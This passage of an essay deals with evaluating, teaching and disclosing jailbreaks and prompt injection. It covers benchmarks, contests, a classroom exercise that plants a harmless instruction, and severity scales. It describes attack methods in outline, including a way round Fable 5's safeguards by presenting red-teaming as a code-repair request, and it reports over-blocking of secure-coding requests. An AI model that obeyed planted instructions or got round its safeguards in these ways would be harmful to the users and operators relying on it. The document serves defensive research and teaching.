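A reader can't use these error rates directly to correct the benchmark's results. If the judge had flagged 37.9% of safe responses throughout, even a perfectly safe model would have scored 37.9% unsafe. The scores of 11.08% and 18.65% are far lower, so the judge must have flagged a smaller share of safe responses on the full benchmark than on the labelled set. MLCommons doesn't give separate error rates for plain and disguised requests, and it says responses to disguised requests are harder to judge. If the false-alarm rate were eight or nine percentage points higher on those responses, that alone could produce the 7.57-point gap between the two scores. False alarms are a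 less convincing explanation for the 21-point gap among the smaller models.

MLCommons warns against treating the unsafe rates as precise, but considers the judge stable enough to grade models relative to one another. MLCommons scores each model against the same reference model, so errors that affect all of them equally should largely cancel out, though it acknowledges that some errors may vary with the model and the attack.

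MLCommons also admits a mistake that outsiders would have struggled to find. It meant to exclude any model that had helped create the attacks, but one attack used Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the eight models tested. The attack may have suited that model unusually well and made its gap look too large. MLCommons calculates that removing the attack wouldn't change the model's grade, but readers can't check this because the attack's identity is secret.

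### What MLCommons published and what it withheld

| Subject | Published | Withheld from the public |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | The taxonomy, and results for each category across all models | The particular attacks, their prompts, templates, settings and code |
| Models | Names, overall grades and Resilience Gaps | Each model's results by hazard or attack category |
| Judge | Its stages, scoring rules and error rates | Its component models, prompts and decision thresholds |

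MLCommons keeps the full record, including every prompt, response and human label. Authorised auditors and trusted researchers may inspect it under controlled conditions. Inspections so far include one member organisation's review of how MLCommons implemented the attacks.

When deciding what to publish, MLCommons assumed that it could never retract anything. It judged each item by the worst realistic harm rather than the typical harm. For each hazard, it considered how severe, widespread and reversible that harm would be, whether the material had a lawful use, how skilled the likely attackers were, and whether they mainly lacked information or physical materials.

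This assessment was unfavourable for weapons of mass harm because specialised knowledge is one of the main barriers to making them. For this hazard, MLCommons expects never to publish anything more detailed than results pooled across all models. Although child sexual exploitation has no lawful use, child-safety experts advised that publishing results for each model would help organisations that respond to such abuse, and MLCommons expects to do so in later versions.

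Results this sensitive also need to be accurate. At a member organisation's suggestion, MLCommons decided not to publish each model's results by category without margins of error. Version 1.0 can't provide these. Its judge returns only "unsafe" or "safe", with no measure of confidence, so any margin would account for sampling error but not the judge's mistakes. Sampling error alone would be large. If a model answered 2 of a hazard's 24 plain requests unsafely, its measured rate would be 8%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 27%. A company could lose customers, or an attacker could choose a target, because of one or two responses.

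The rule is sensible, but MLCommons applies it only to the detailed results. It still published an overall gap for each named model, and the judge's errors affect those figures too.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, published more about individual models. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it estimated what an attacker using its tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak. It defined this as a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For Grok 4.5, the estimate was $58 across all the domains tested and $24 for cyber attacks alone. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

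FAR.AI withheld some of its attacks but named a model's weakest domain. MLCommons refuses to name models' weakest domains. One reason may be that companies can repair models they host, whereas nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Naming a model's weakest domain puts pressure on its developer, but it also tells attackers where to start.

### The case for open prompts

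*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) argues for publishing the prompts. It says many jailbreak papers can't be reproduced because researchers withhold prompts, keep their code closed or test commercial models that later change. The benchmark includes an open archive of jailbreaks, where each entry records the prompt, the model's response, the verdict on that response, the number of queries the attack needed and the attack's settings.

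With this record, a sceptic can rerun the attack or, if the model has changed, score the old response again. Such records could have helped MLCommons, which couldn't reproduce the success rates reported for some published attacks, partly because researchers define success differently. Some count any response without an explicit refusal, others require a real attempt to answer, and others require the response to achieve the harmful aim. If the original researchers had published their prompts and responses, MLCommons could have rescored the responses under its own rules and seen how much of the difference in success rates came from the definition.

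Open material also lets others check the judge. Chao and colleagues compared six automated judges on 300 prompts and responses and published the set. Three experts had labelled most of the examples. A judge that looked for fixed phrases wrongly flagged 64.2% of the harmless examples, while one using Llama-3-70B wrongly flagged 11.6% of those and missed 5.5% of the harmful ones. Anyone with a new judge can test it on the same examples, but only people with controlled access to MLCommons's judge can run that one on them.

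Evtimov and colleagues similarly complain that AI companies often cite private benchmarks in their system cards, which leaves researchers without a common way to track progress.

MLCommons argues that a public test soon stops measuring what it should. A developer can train a model to refuse the published prompts and tune its responses to score well with a published judge. The score then improves even though a slightly different attack still works. Chao and colleagues regard the same training as a benefit, because their archive can help developers harden models against known jailbreaks. Both can be right, since training on old attacks may protect users from people who copy them, but the developer then needs new attacks to find out whether the model has improved in general.

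A benchmark can publish some prompts and keep others for the test. MLCommons does this with its ordinary safety benchmark, which has a public practice set and a private official set. Its jailbreak benchmark doesn't yet benefit fully from the private set, because its seed prompts come from the public one. A developer could have trained a model to refuse those plain requests. If disguised versions still worked, the gap between the model's results on plain and disguised requests would grow, even though the model had become no easier to jailbreak. MLCommons plans to move the jailbreak benchmark to the private set. Other researchers have tried generating new prompts for each round of testing.

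### Whether controlled access is enough

An auditor with the full record could confirm that MLCommons ran the tests, rescore a sample of responses and look for more overlaps like the one with Qwen. This could be a better way to check a published score than releasing the prompts, because the auditor would see the exact responses instead of trying to reproduce them.

But the arrangement depends on who is given access and what they may report. A review of the attack code by one member organisation is useful, but it isn't an independent audit of the results. MLCommons argues that developers shouldn't be the only ones to vouch for their own systems, and the same reasoning applies to benchmark owners. MLCommons should publish its criteria for access, admit reviewers who are neither members nor developers of the tested models, and let them publish unfavourable findings without the prompts.

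The records that Goel and colleagues list for auditors include a log of prompts, responses, timestamps and model versions, with a registry of hashes. If MLCommons published the hashes with the results, an auditor could later confirm that nobody had changed the files. The auditor would still have to read the tests, because hashes can't show that they were well designed.

Controlled access serves research less well than open publication. A student with an idea for a new defence can download JailbreakBench and start the same day, but may never qualify as a trusted researcher at MLCommons. It is probably best to publish older attacks for research and keep a private set of attacks for scoring, with regular outside audits, although the public would still have to rely on the auditors.

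### What a test report should contain

Readers need to know the exact version and settings of the system tested. Cisco found that turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast lowered the success rate of attacks spread over several messages by 44.83 percentage points. If a report gives only the model's name, its results could therefore be far off for a customer whose product uses different settings.

The threat model matters just as much. In Cisco's tests, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.74% of the time when the attacker could send only one message and 24.68% when the attacker could continue the conversation. For Gemini 3 Pro, the rate rose from 18.10% to 73.35%. Some models resisted attacks better in longer conversations, so readers can't estimate one rate from the other.

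Because repeated attempts raise an attacker's chances, the report should give the number of attempts and say whether testers revised their text after failures. It should also define success precisely enough that someone else could apply the definition, and describe the possible error from both the sample and the judge. The table below shows an invented report on the shop's assistant.

| Item | Entry |
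|---|---|
| System version | Assistant release 3.2, with the exact model version, settings, system prompt version and tools on the test date |
| Threat model | A stranger who can post product reviews but can't see the assistant's answers or the system prompt |
| Number of attempts | 40 wordings, each run 50 times, for 2,000 runs; no revision after failures |
| Success criterion | Diverted: the assistant proposes a message the customer didn't ask for. Completed: an invented address reaches the test mailbox |
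| Result | Diverted in 60 runs (3%); completed in 8 (0.4%); the assistant answered the customer correctly in 91% of runs, against 94% without attack |
| Error | Two people reread 200 runs and disagreed with the automatic score on 3. All 8 completed attacks came from 2 wordings, so a different set of 40 could give a very different rate |
| Withheld, and why | The 40 wordings, because the flaw is still open. The model's developer has them, and an outside auditor may inspect them |

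The report should say why the prompts are withheld, because the reason determines how long they should stay secret. The shop's reason no longer applies once it has fixed the flaw and retested the assistant. If it wants to keep the prompts secret after that to reuse them in next year's test, it should say so and give a date when it will retire them.

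## Teaching prompt injection in courses, exercises and AI tutoring

Even a good test report is useful only to readers who understand it. Many people who use an AI assistant at work have never heard of indirect injection, and many who build assistants learned security on web applications, where SQL injection has a fix that works. Both groups need teaching, but most of them can learn what they need without seeing a working attack.

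### What each audience has to be able to do

Employees who use an AI assistant should learn that it may act on text a stranger wrote. They should check what the assistant did as well as what it answered, and refuse to approve actions they don't understand. If something looks wrong, they should report it without pasting the text into another assistant. To do this, they need to know only the consequence and the class of attack, the two least detailed of the six levels set out earlier.

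A list of suspicious phrases would be a poor substitute. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest in which people attacked a simulated email assistant. Many of the successful attacks read like ordinary work email. Two versions of a commercial text classifier caught only 60% and 68% of the first-phase attacks that had got the assistant to use its email tool, and an employee skimming email for odd wording is unlikely to do better.

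Developers have to trace how outside text reaches the model, list what the assistant is allowed to do at that point, change the design and test the change. They need to understand how an attack works and know enough about its structure to write test cases, but they can learn the method using a harmless instruction.

Authorised testers are the exception because their job is to find attacks that nobody has described yet. They have to write attack text and revise it when it fails. They also have to learn the routine parts of the work, such as staying within the written permission and storing samples safely.

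### A complete classroom exercise

The instructor builds a practice assistant for an invented office. It can search a folder of ten documents, answer questions about them and post notes on a shared noticeboard. It has no real accounts or data. In one document, a stationery supplier's catalogue, the instructor plants a single sentence instructing any assistant that reads the file to post the word "marigold" on the noticeboard. Students should open the folder only through the practice assistant, since their own assistants might follow the instruction too.

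A student asks the assistant which supplier sells the cheapest paper. The assistant answers correctly, but the word "marigold" appears on the noticeboard, and the students have to explain why.

Students can trace the route using the "threat snapshot" from *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025). A threat snapshot describes a single call to the model: what the agent is for, what state it has reached, the full text it would normally receive, where the attacker's text enters, and how to score the result. One call is enough because the model keeps no memory between calls. The application sends it everything it needs each time, so whatever prompted the note must be in the text of the call that proposed it. The students open that call in the log and find the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the question and the catalogue. Only the catalogue contains a sentence requesting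 the word. They delete that sentence and run the question again to confirm that it was the cause.

The sentence relied on permission to post to the noticeboard, which wasn't needed to answer a question about paper. Students who get this far have usually found the design fault as well.

The class then splits into two groups to repair it. The first adds a line to the system prompt telling the assistant to ignore instructions in documents. The second changes the application to make the posting tool available only when a user presses a "post a note" button, and the assistant then works from the user's words without opening any documents. Both groups put the sentence back and ask the question 20 times. They also check that the assistant can still find the cheapest paper and post a reminder.

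Suppose "marigold" never reaches the noticeboard in either group's test. For the first group this is weak evidence, because an assistant that still obeyed the sentence 14% of the time would pass all 20 runs in about one test in twenty. The second group doesn't have to rely on this result, because its assistant can't post while it answers questions.

In the last round, the groups swap assistants and reword the planted sentence, still asking only for the marker. The first group's repair may well fail after a few attempts. The second group's repair keeps the marker off the noticeboard, but it may still appear in the assistant's answer. Staff can stop after watching the first run, developers should do everything up to the retest, and testers need the last round most.

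### Games and contests

Larger versions of that last round already exist. More than a million people have played Gandalf, which the security company Lakera put online in May 2023. The game gives a model a password and challenges the player to extract it. The player needs the password to move on, so no one has to grade the attempts.

In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) describe a randomised version of the Gandalf game that they ran for five weeks in late 2024. Each player got one of three OpenAI models and one of three applications: an open-ended chatbot, a summariser or a chatbot limited to certain topics. Players started with two easy levels, then faced three defences in random order: a check for forbidden strings, a second model that looked for malicious behaviour, and a long, strict system prompt. The final level combined all three defences.

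Players solved 1.0–1.3 levels on average against the summariser and 1.5–2.0 against the open-ended chatbot, which suggests that a narrow application is easier to defend. Only 2.9–6.4% of those who reached the final level beat it. The rate was lowest for the open-ended chatbot, even though players solved more levels against it, probably because the harder applications had already eliminated their weaker players. The three defences also complemented one another. When the researchers sent players' last prompts to all of them, only 14.5% were stopped by every one.

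A player never sees what these defences do to honest users. Pfister and colleagues therefore score a defence by

*V* = (1 − *λ*)*Q* + *λR*,

where *Q* is security, such as the share of attackers who never succeed, *R* is usefulness, such as the share of honest sessions that finish without a block, and *λ* is the weight the developer gives to honest users. Locking people out after three flagged messages would have stopped 75% of the attacks that beat every defence, but it would also lock out some people with awkward but legitimate questions. Strict system prompts shortened the model's answers even when nothing was blocked. An instructor who uses Gandalf could have students calculate *V* for each level, so that they don't come away thinking the strictest defence is the best.

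*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) describes a contest in which over 2,800 people submitted more than 600,000 prompts to try to make a model abandon its task and produce a target output, such as a set phrase. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) describes a contest in which participants wrote defences as well as attacks. Defenders could add filters in code or use a second model, and attackers could continue over several messages.

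All of these involve typing to a chatbot. LLMail-Inject, which Microsoft researchers helped to organise, is closer to the attacks that matter for agents. The participant writes an email, and a simulated user later asks an assistant about the inbox. The participant wins if the email reaches the model, escapes detection and makes the assistant send a message with the right address and content. Participants knew which defences they faced and learned which steps had succeeded, but couldn't see the assistant's answer.

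Fewer than 1% of the first phase's 370,724 submissions completed every step. Successful teams averaged 89 attempts before first beating a text classifier and 506 before beating a language model acting as judge. In the second phase, nobody solved the levels that combined GPT-4o-mini with every defence. That phase also introduced several other changes at once, so Abdelnabi and colleagues can't tell which helped.

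The security company Gray Swan runs contests against a wider range of agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a spring 2025 contest with 22 models and 44 scenarios. Participants got every model to break its rules, with over 62,000 successful attempts in total. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%, so a course that uses only chat games leaves out the more successful type of attack.

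In Gray Swan's next contest, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), most attacks counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final answer. Participants succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are an upper bound for attacks confined to one turn, since participants could read the whole conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to aim for. The result is still a good reason to teach staff to check an assistant's actions, since its answer may show no sign of an attack.

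The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes further rounds that ran until August 2026 and a three-week public bounty for attacks on production agents. It calls the bounty the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind, but Reflection, which published the report, co-sponsored the bounty.

### Which contests released the attacks

| Contest | Participants | Attacks collected | Attack texts released |
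|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, randomised version | 15,448 | 279,675 prompts | The dataset, without prompts containing personal information |
| LLMail-Inject | 839 | 461,640 attempts, 208,095 of them distinct | All |
| Gray Swan, spring 2025 | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million attempts | None, according to Abdelnabi and colleagues |
| Gray Swan, indirect injection | 464 | 271,588 attempts | 95 |

Pfister and colleagues released their data because they believe openness lets the community learn from weaknesses and repair them. Their licence forbids using the data to attack a system without its owner's consent. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that their collection could improve attacks as well as defences. They published it with the contest platform and most of the defences to support testing, training and further contests. They had told participants that submissions would become public.

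Gray Swan was more cautious. It planned to publish the test cases from its spring contest but keep a private leaderboard, to keep developers from tuning models to known attacks and to prevent misuse. From the later contest it published the test environment without the attack texts, plus 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen, an open-weight model, and on none of the closed models. Each developer received the attacks on its own models, and the British and American government AI institutes received everything.

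The choice of Qwen fits what Dziemian and colleagues found when they tested attacks that had worked on one model against the others. The 44 sampled attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on every other model, while none of the sampled attacks that had worked on Qwen succeeded on Opus 4.5. An attack that works on a weak model is therefore a much safer classroom example than one that works on a strong model.

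Lakera's other collection contains 194,331 distinct attacks from a game built around threat snapshots. Bazinska and colleagues say they release the dataset, but Abdelnabi and colleagues say the public part is only a subset labelled as lower quality.

### Whether defenders have to attack

People who teach by having students attempt attacks argue that reading gives a false picture of the problem. A developer who has only read about injection may think of it as a bad phrase that a filter should catch. After an hour of trying attacks, she knows that she can reword a failed attempt in seconds, and that each defence changes what she writes next. She may also discover difficulties that a description leaves out. In LLMail-Inject, disguising an instruction well enough to pass the detector also made the assistant less likely to follow it. The assistant used its email tool in about 19% of the attacks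 that the defences detected but only 4% of those they missed.

This is a good argument for attacking something, but the target can be a system built for the purpose. *A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum* (2025) describes a university course in which students attack only practice systems. They try prompt injection on a review site and get applications to disclose their prompts. They then poison a document so that an agent with access to a command line runs a command it shouldn't.

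A practice target protects real systems during an exercise, but the attacks students write for it may still work elsewhere. Participants wrote their LLMail-Inject emails for two fairly small models, and the attacks later worked unchanged 58% of the time on GPT-4o and 22.8% on GPT-5. After a language model rewrote the emails for a different goal, they got GPT-4o to delete calendar entries 45% of the time. An instructor should therefore treat a successful submission as an attack sample, keep it within the class and delete it when the course ends.

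It is still unknown whether any of this makes people better defenders. We found no study of what people learn from being taught prompt injection, though education journals may contain one. The papers on Gandalf and LLMail-Inject measure attacks and defences, not what the players learned. The nearest evidence is *Cracking Aegis* (2025), a study of a game about privacy in which 22 people played the attacker. They said they were more careful with their personal data afterwards, but that doesn't show that they were, or that they could design a safer assistant. A course could find out more by giving students an unfamiliar assistant a month later and asking them to mark the route an injection could take and the permission the assistant doesn't need.

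### AI systems as teachers

Students will also ask chatbots to explain prompt injection, and some may use direct injection to make an AI tutor reveal an answer it was instructed to withhold. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (2026) compares defences by their security, usability and speed. People learning security, though, are more immediately affected by which topics the tutor will discuss.

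In July 2026, Anthropic published a post that explained how its model Claude Fable 5 handles security requests and proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks. The model's classifiers sort cyber requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, spreading malware, smuggling out stolen data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Exploit development, red-teaming, penetration testing | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate |
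| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but still block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Education, awareness training, high-level descriptions, secure coding | Allow; any block is probably a mistake |

Anthropic doesn't call exploit development "prohibited", because security professionals do it every day. Whether it is legitimate depends on who is doing it and with whose permission, and a classifier can't determine either from the request alone.

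The categories don't mention prompt injection, so we have to infer where it fits. Explaining it to staff should count as education, and reviewing a developer's design should count as secure coding. A request for text that takes over a particular company's mail assistant looks like red-teaming, even if the person asking works there. Exercises in getting Claude to reveal its system prompt fall outside the categories, since Anthropic says it doesn't try to stop people from doing this.

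In practice, the classifiers block more requests than the table suggests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic calls this band of requests the "safety margin", and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Fable 5 notifies the user of a block and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the student may still get an answer, though from a weaker model.

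Security practitioners complained about this as soon as the model came out in June. In TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026), the security veteran Matt Suiche said even a request to write secure code triggered the downgrade, and that the blocking "seems to be keyword based". SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* quotes a complaint that the model refused to read a blog post. Anthropic's table lists secure coding as benign, so at least Suiche's example is an error by the company's own standard. Later that month, Anthropic added a classifier to stop a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had found, and admitted that the classifier would flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

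SecurityWeek reported early data in which at least 95% of sessions never triggered the fallback. That is reassuring for most users, but it doesn't show how often security students are affected. If they account for 1% of sessions, Fable 5 could pass every one of those sessions to the older model and still meet the 95% figure. Updates can reduce false positives, however. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic announced that the updated classifier blocks many fewer harmless biology requests than it did at launch.

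Franceschi-Bicchierai reports in the TechCrunch article that professionals can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and face fewer restrictions if approved. OpenAI has a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber. Both companies make some help depend on who is asking as well as on what they ask. This suits an employed tester better than a student, who may have no employer to vouch for her. Her instructor can still run the marigold exercise, since it needs only one harmless sentence, which the instructor can write without an AI's help.

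## Which details to withhold, and whether withholding works

The marigold exercise works because the instructor can give the attack a harmless goal. A researcher reporting a real jailbreak usually can't, because her readers want to know what the model gave away and how she got it. She has to decide whether each detail only documents the weakness or materially reduces the effort, skill or resources someone would need to exploit it, and choose what to print on that basis.

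The success rate, the model's version and the resulting harm mostly document the weakness. A finished attack template spares an attacker nearly all of the work. Whether to withhold details between these extremes depends on what readers could already do without the paper, so a detail that is harmless for one model may be dangerous for another.

Based on FAR.AI's cost estimates in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, publishing a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro would save an attacker with FAR.AI's tools less than $300, while publishing one for Claude Fable 5 would save more than $14,000. So the case for withholding is strongest for the best-defended models. These figures don't account for skill, though, and someone who couldn't run FAR.AI's tools would gain from any of these jailbreaks.

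### Severity, transfer, repair and publicity

How much a jailbreak matters depends on the help it unlocks. Soon after Fable 5's release, Amazon researchers got round its safeguards by presenting a red-teaming exercise as a request to repair code. According to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same security holes. Techzine therefore agrees with Anthropic that the jailbreak was minor, but admits it knows few of the specifics.

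The same case shows a limit on withholding, because the trick is so simple that describing it almost gives away the prompt. Kumari's *Explained* describes a similar technique, Crescendo, which Microsoft researchers identified in 2024. It reaches forbidden material through a series of ordinary-looking questions, so an author has no special wording to leave out.

An attack may also transfer to models that the author never tested. 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for AI, includes this in a score out of ten, which 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* sets out:

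score = 10 × (0.25*V* + 0.15*M* + 0.3*S* + 0.3*F*).

*V* is the share of companies whose models the attack beats, *M* is the share of models, *S* is the share of subjects an attacker can adapt it to, and *F* is the average quality of the output. In 0DIN's example, an attack beats models from 3 of 5 companies and 7 of 10 models overall, works in 2 of 3 subjects and has a quality of 80%, for a score of 6.95. If it had beaten only one model, it would have scored 5.05. The formula doesn't include whether attackers could get the same help elsewhere, so a high score isn't enough reason to withhold a prompt. But an author should try a prompt on other companies' models before printing it.

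How long a detail stays dangerous depends on how easily the developer can repair the weakness. A company that hosts its own model can add a classifier that protects every user at once, whereas a software company has to get its customers to install a patch. But the classifier that Anthropic added after Amazon's finding also flagged harmless coding requests more often. If no repair is expected, there is no obvious date to release a withheld prompt.

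If a prompt is already public, leaving it out of a paper does little, because many other copies exist. But authors should be strict about what counts as public. A prompt that anyone can find with one search counts, but one that a few hobbyists share in a private chat does not, and a paper would bring it to people who would never have looked for it.

### Anthropic's severity scale

In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS) for jailbreaks that unlock help with hacking. It has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on the sum of its scores on four axes.

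| Axis | What it measures | Scores low | Scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Existing tools do the same job | The output is at expert level, or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many different targets and tasks it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into a running attack | The user needs skill and has to steer the model | The model does most of the work |
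| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain and ease of weaponisation concern different kinds of expertise. Capability gain is higher if the output would help even an experienced hacker, while ease of weaponisation is higher if someone with no talent for prompting language models could use the jailbreak. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because an attacker who has to pick the one good answer out of ten still has to supply the expert judgement.

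If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise the sum sets a minimum level, and Anthropic can assign a higher one. It might do so if a fix is unlikely soon, if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another unfixed flaw, or if a single output is dangerous enough by itself.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports two of Anthropic's examples: a publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, and a harmless SQL injection example from common tutorials is rated CJS-0. In Mitchell's summary of the underlying rule, a technique counts as severe only if it gives attackers something they can't easily get elsewhere, or saves them a substantial amount of skill, time or money. This is close to the test at the start of this section.

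Anthropic's most useful example involves Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging tool that a huge number of Java programs included. The flaw let attackers run their own code on other people's servers and became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model to find it at different times. The model does the same thing each time, but the capability gain depends on whether other tools or models can also find the flaw. In the versions set in December 2021, Anthropic assumes that none can, so the gain is high. In the present-day version, every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

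The example also shows why Anthropic needs to be able to raise a level. Suppose the jailbreak of 2021 worked only for Log4Shell. Its breadth score would be zero, which would hold down the total even though the output endangered servers worldwide. Anthropic lists a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software as a reason to raise the level, even if the jailbreak technique is narrow or unreliable.

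An author who rightly withheld that prompt in 2021 could publish it today if all it can do is get a model to find Log4Shell. A tester who tries a jailbreak only on old flaws will find that it adds nothing to existing scanners, but the same prompt might also get a model to find a flaw that nobody knows about. The author should therefore test it on more than known flaws before calling it harmless.

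### How publication changes the rating

A jailbreak scores zero for discoverability while a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and gets full marks once the reporter publishes it, so publication can move it up a level without any change in the prompt or the model. An author who rates a jailbreak while it is secret, then cites the low rating as a reason to publish, has left out the effect of publishing. She should rate it as though her readers already had it. If she also plans to release a program that runs the attack, she should rate ease of weaponisation as though they had that program too.

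But a high severity level isn't always a reason to withhold a prompt. The CJS-4 prompt in Mitchell's report gets the top rating partly because people have already shared it publicly. The model's developer should treat it as an emergency, but leaving it out of a paper protects hardly anyone. The decision to publish should depend less on the total severity than on how much the paper would add to it. Publishing a secret jailbreak with a large capability gain would add the most.

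### Who grades the jailbreak

Under Anthropic's draft scale, companies grade the failures of their own safeguards. Anthropic published the scale just after a US government restriction had kept Fable 5 offline for three weeks over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor. The scale depends heavily on capability gain, which supports that view. Techzine describes Anthropic as bidding to write a rulebook for the entire industry.

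The floor prevents Anthropic from lowering a calculated level, but it is a limited check because Anthropic also assigns the four scores that produce the level and decides which existing tools to compare the jailbreak with. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* says Anthropic runs a locked-down reporting programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but an open one for cyber, and that the difference seems to follow outside pressure rather than severity. This is one set of researchers' interpretation of the company's motives, but self-grading would hide that kind of bias.

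A shared scale would help. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the framework scores four components from 0 to 3: capability gain, scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. These closely match Anthropic's axes, though nobody has confirmed whether Anthropic helped write the framework. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then.

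The forum also compares each jailbreak with what an attacker could use instead. A jailbreak that gets a model to flood a website with traffic scores zero unless the model does it better than services sold on the black market. The forum stresses that jailbreaks scoring zero can still be harmful, and leaves them to a platform's own policies and the ordinary security ratings.

If several companies use one scale, outsiders can see when a company rates its own failures more gently than its competitors'. But the forum's members are the companies being assessed. Researchers aren't neutral either, because a critical rating brings them attention and sometimes money. It would be fairer if the reporter and the developer each published their four scores with reasons, and someone independent of both settled any large difference.

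### How authors justify their choices

Authors who weigh the same risks in their ethics statements reach different decisions. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) describes 15 conversations in which an automated attacker tried to jailbreak three leading models, succeeding in four. Owiredu-Ashley leaves out the successful prompts, arguing that the general approaches are already in the literature and that the exact wording could help attackers without a matching benefit to research. Anyone who wants to replicate the work can ask him for the full material. He also withholds the descriptions of two of the five harmful goals, but offers summaries to verified safety researchers.

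He didn't notify the models' developers, reasoning that the approaches were widely known and he had found no new technical flaw. This seems inconsistent with his reason for withholding the prompts. If the exact wording would help an attacker, it would also help Anthropic, Google and OpenAI test their defences, and he could have sent it to them privately.

Owiredu-Ashley says he is releasing the model he trained to write the attacks, which is a larger problem. He trained it because GPT-4 had refused about 85% of requests to write them in early tests. Four prompts may stop working at the next update, but the attacker model can write more, so by the test of material assistance it is probably more dangerous to publish than the prompts. He acknowledges that the framework is dual-use and expects people to use it mainly for defence.

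Ackles and Whitson (2026) made the opposite choice in *Blind Compliance*, which reprints much of a well-known jailbreak and compares its language with that of coercive control in abusive relationships. In their ethics statement, they say that jailbreaks circulate freely among the people who collect them but get little study elsewhere, so they expected publication to help security researchers more than attackers. They also say they couldn't have made their argument without the text.

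The second reason is a good one for a close reading, since readers can't judge claims about wording they haven't seen. But needing to print the text doesn't make it safe to print, so the decision depends on the first reason. Ackles and Whitson were right to also consider whether their analysis could make such jailbreaks more common or more effective. When a text is already easy to find, an explanation of why it works may help an attacker more than another copy.

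Some authors withhold prompts for reasons unrelated to attackers. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* keeps its benchmark items private so that they stay out of models' training data. Requests for those items should be answered differently from requests for Owiredu-Ashley's prompts, because even a trustworthy person could spoil a benchmark by posting it online.

Conferences increasingly require authors to explain these choices. FAccT 2027, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, expects a statement of ethical considerations, according to working notes that Ackles and Whitson include in an appendix. USENIX Security, a leading security conference, began requiring authors in 2025 to share their code and data or justify anything they withhold. In its call for papers, the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy expected authors to tell affected companies about a flaw and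 treated 45 to 90 days' notice before publication as reasonable. Conferences revise these rules often, so authors should check the current call.

A policy of sharing by default puts the burden of justification on researchers who withhold details. Owiredu-Ashley would have to defend leaving his prompts out, while Ackles and Whitson would have less to explain. This default is reasonable for most computer science, where secrecy usually just makes results harder to check. For a working jailbreak, reviewers should demand reasons for publishing as well as for withholding.

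### The older argument over software flaws

Security researchers had much the same argument about ordinary software. Supporters of full disclosure published everything they knew about a flaw, often including code that exploited it. They said companies ignored private reports, and that administrators could protect themselves only against flaws they knew about. In 2001 Scott Culp, who ran Microsoft's security response centre, argued in his essay *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* that people could warn users about a flaw without publishing instructions for exploiting it. He said such instructions had helped people write that year's computer worms.

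In its July post, Anthropic says the security community has long considered responsible public disclosure a net benefit, because defenders gain more from knowing what to fix than attackers gain from the same reports. But it also says attackers sometimes build exploits from public reports or from the patches themselves, so it blocks Fable 5 from generating exploits automatically.

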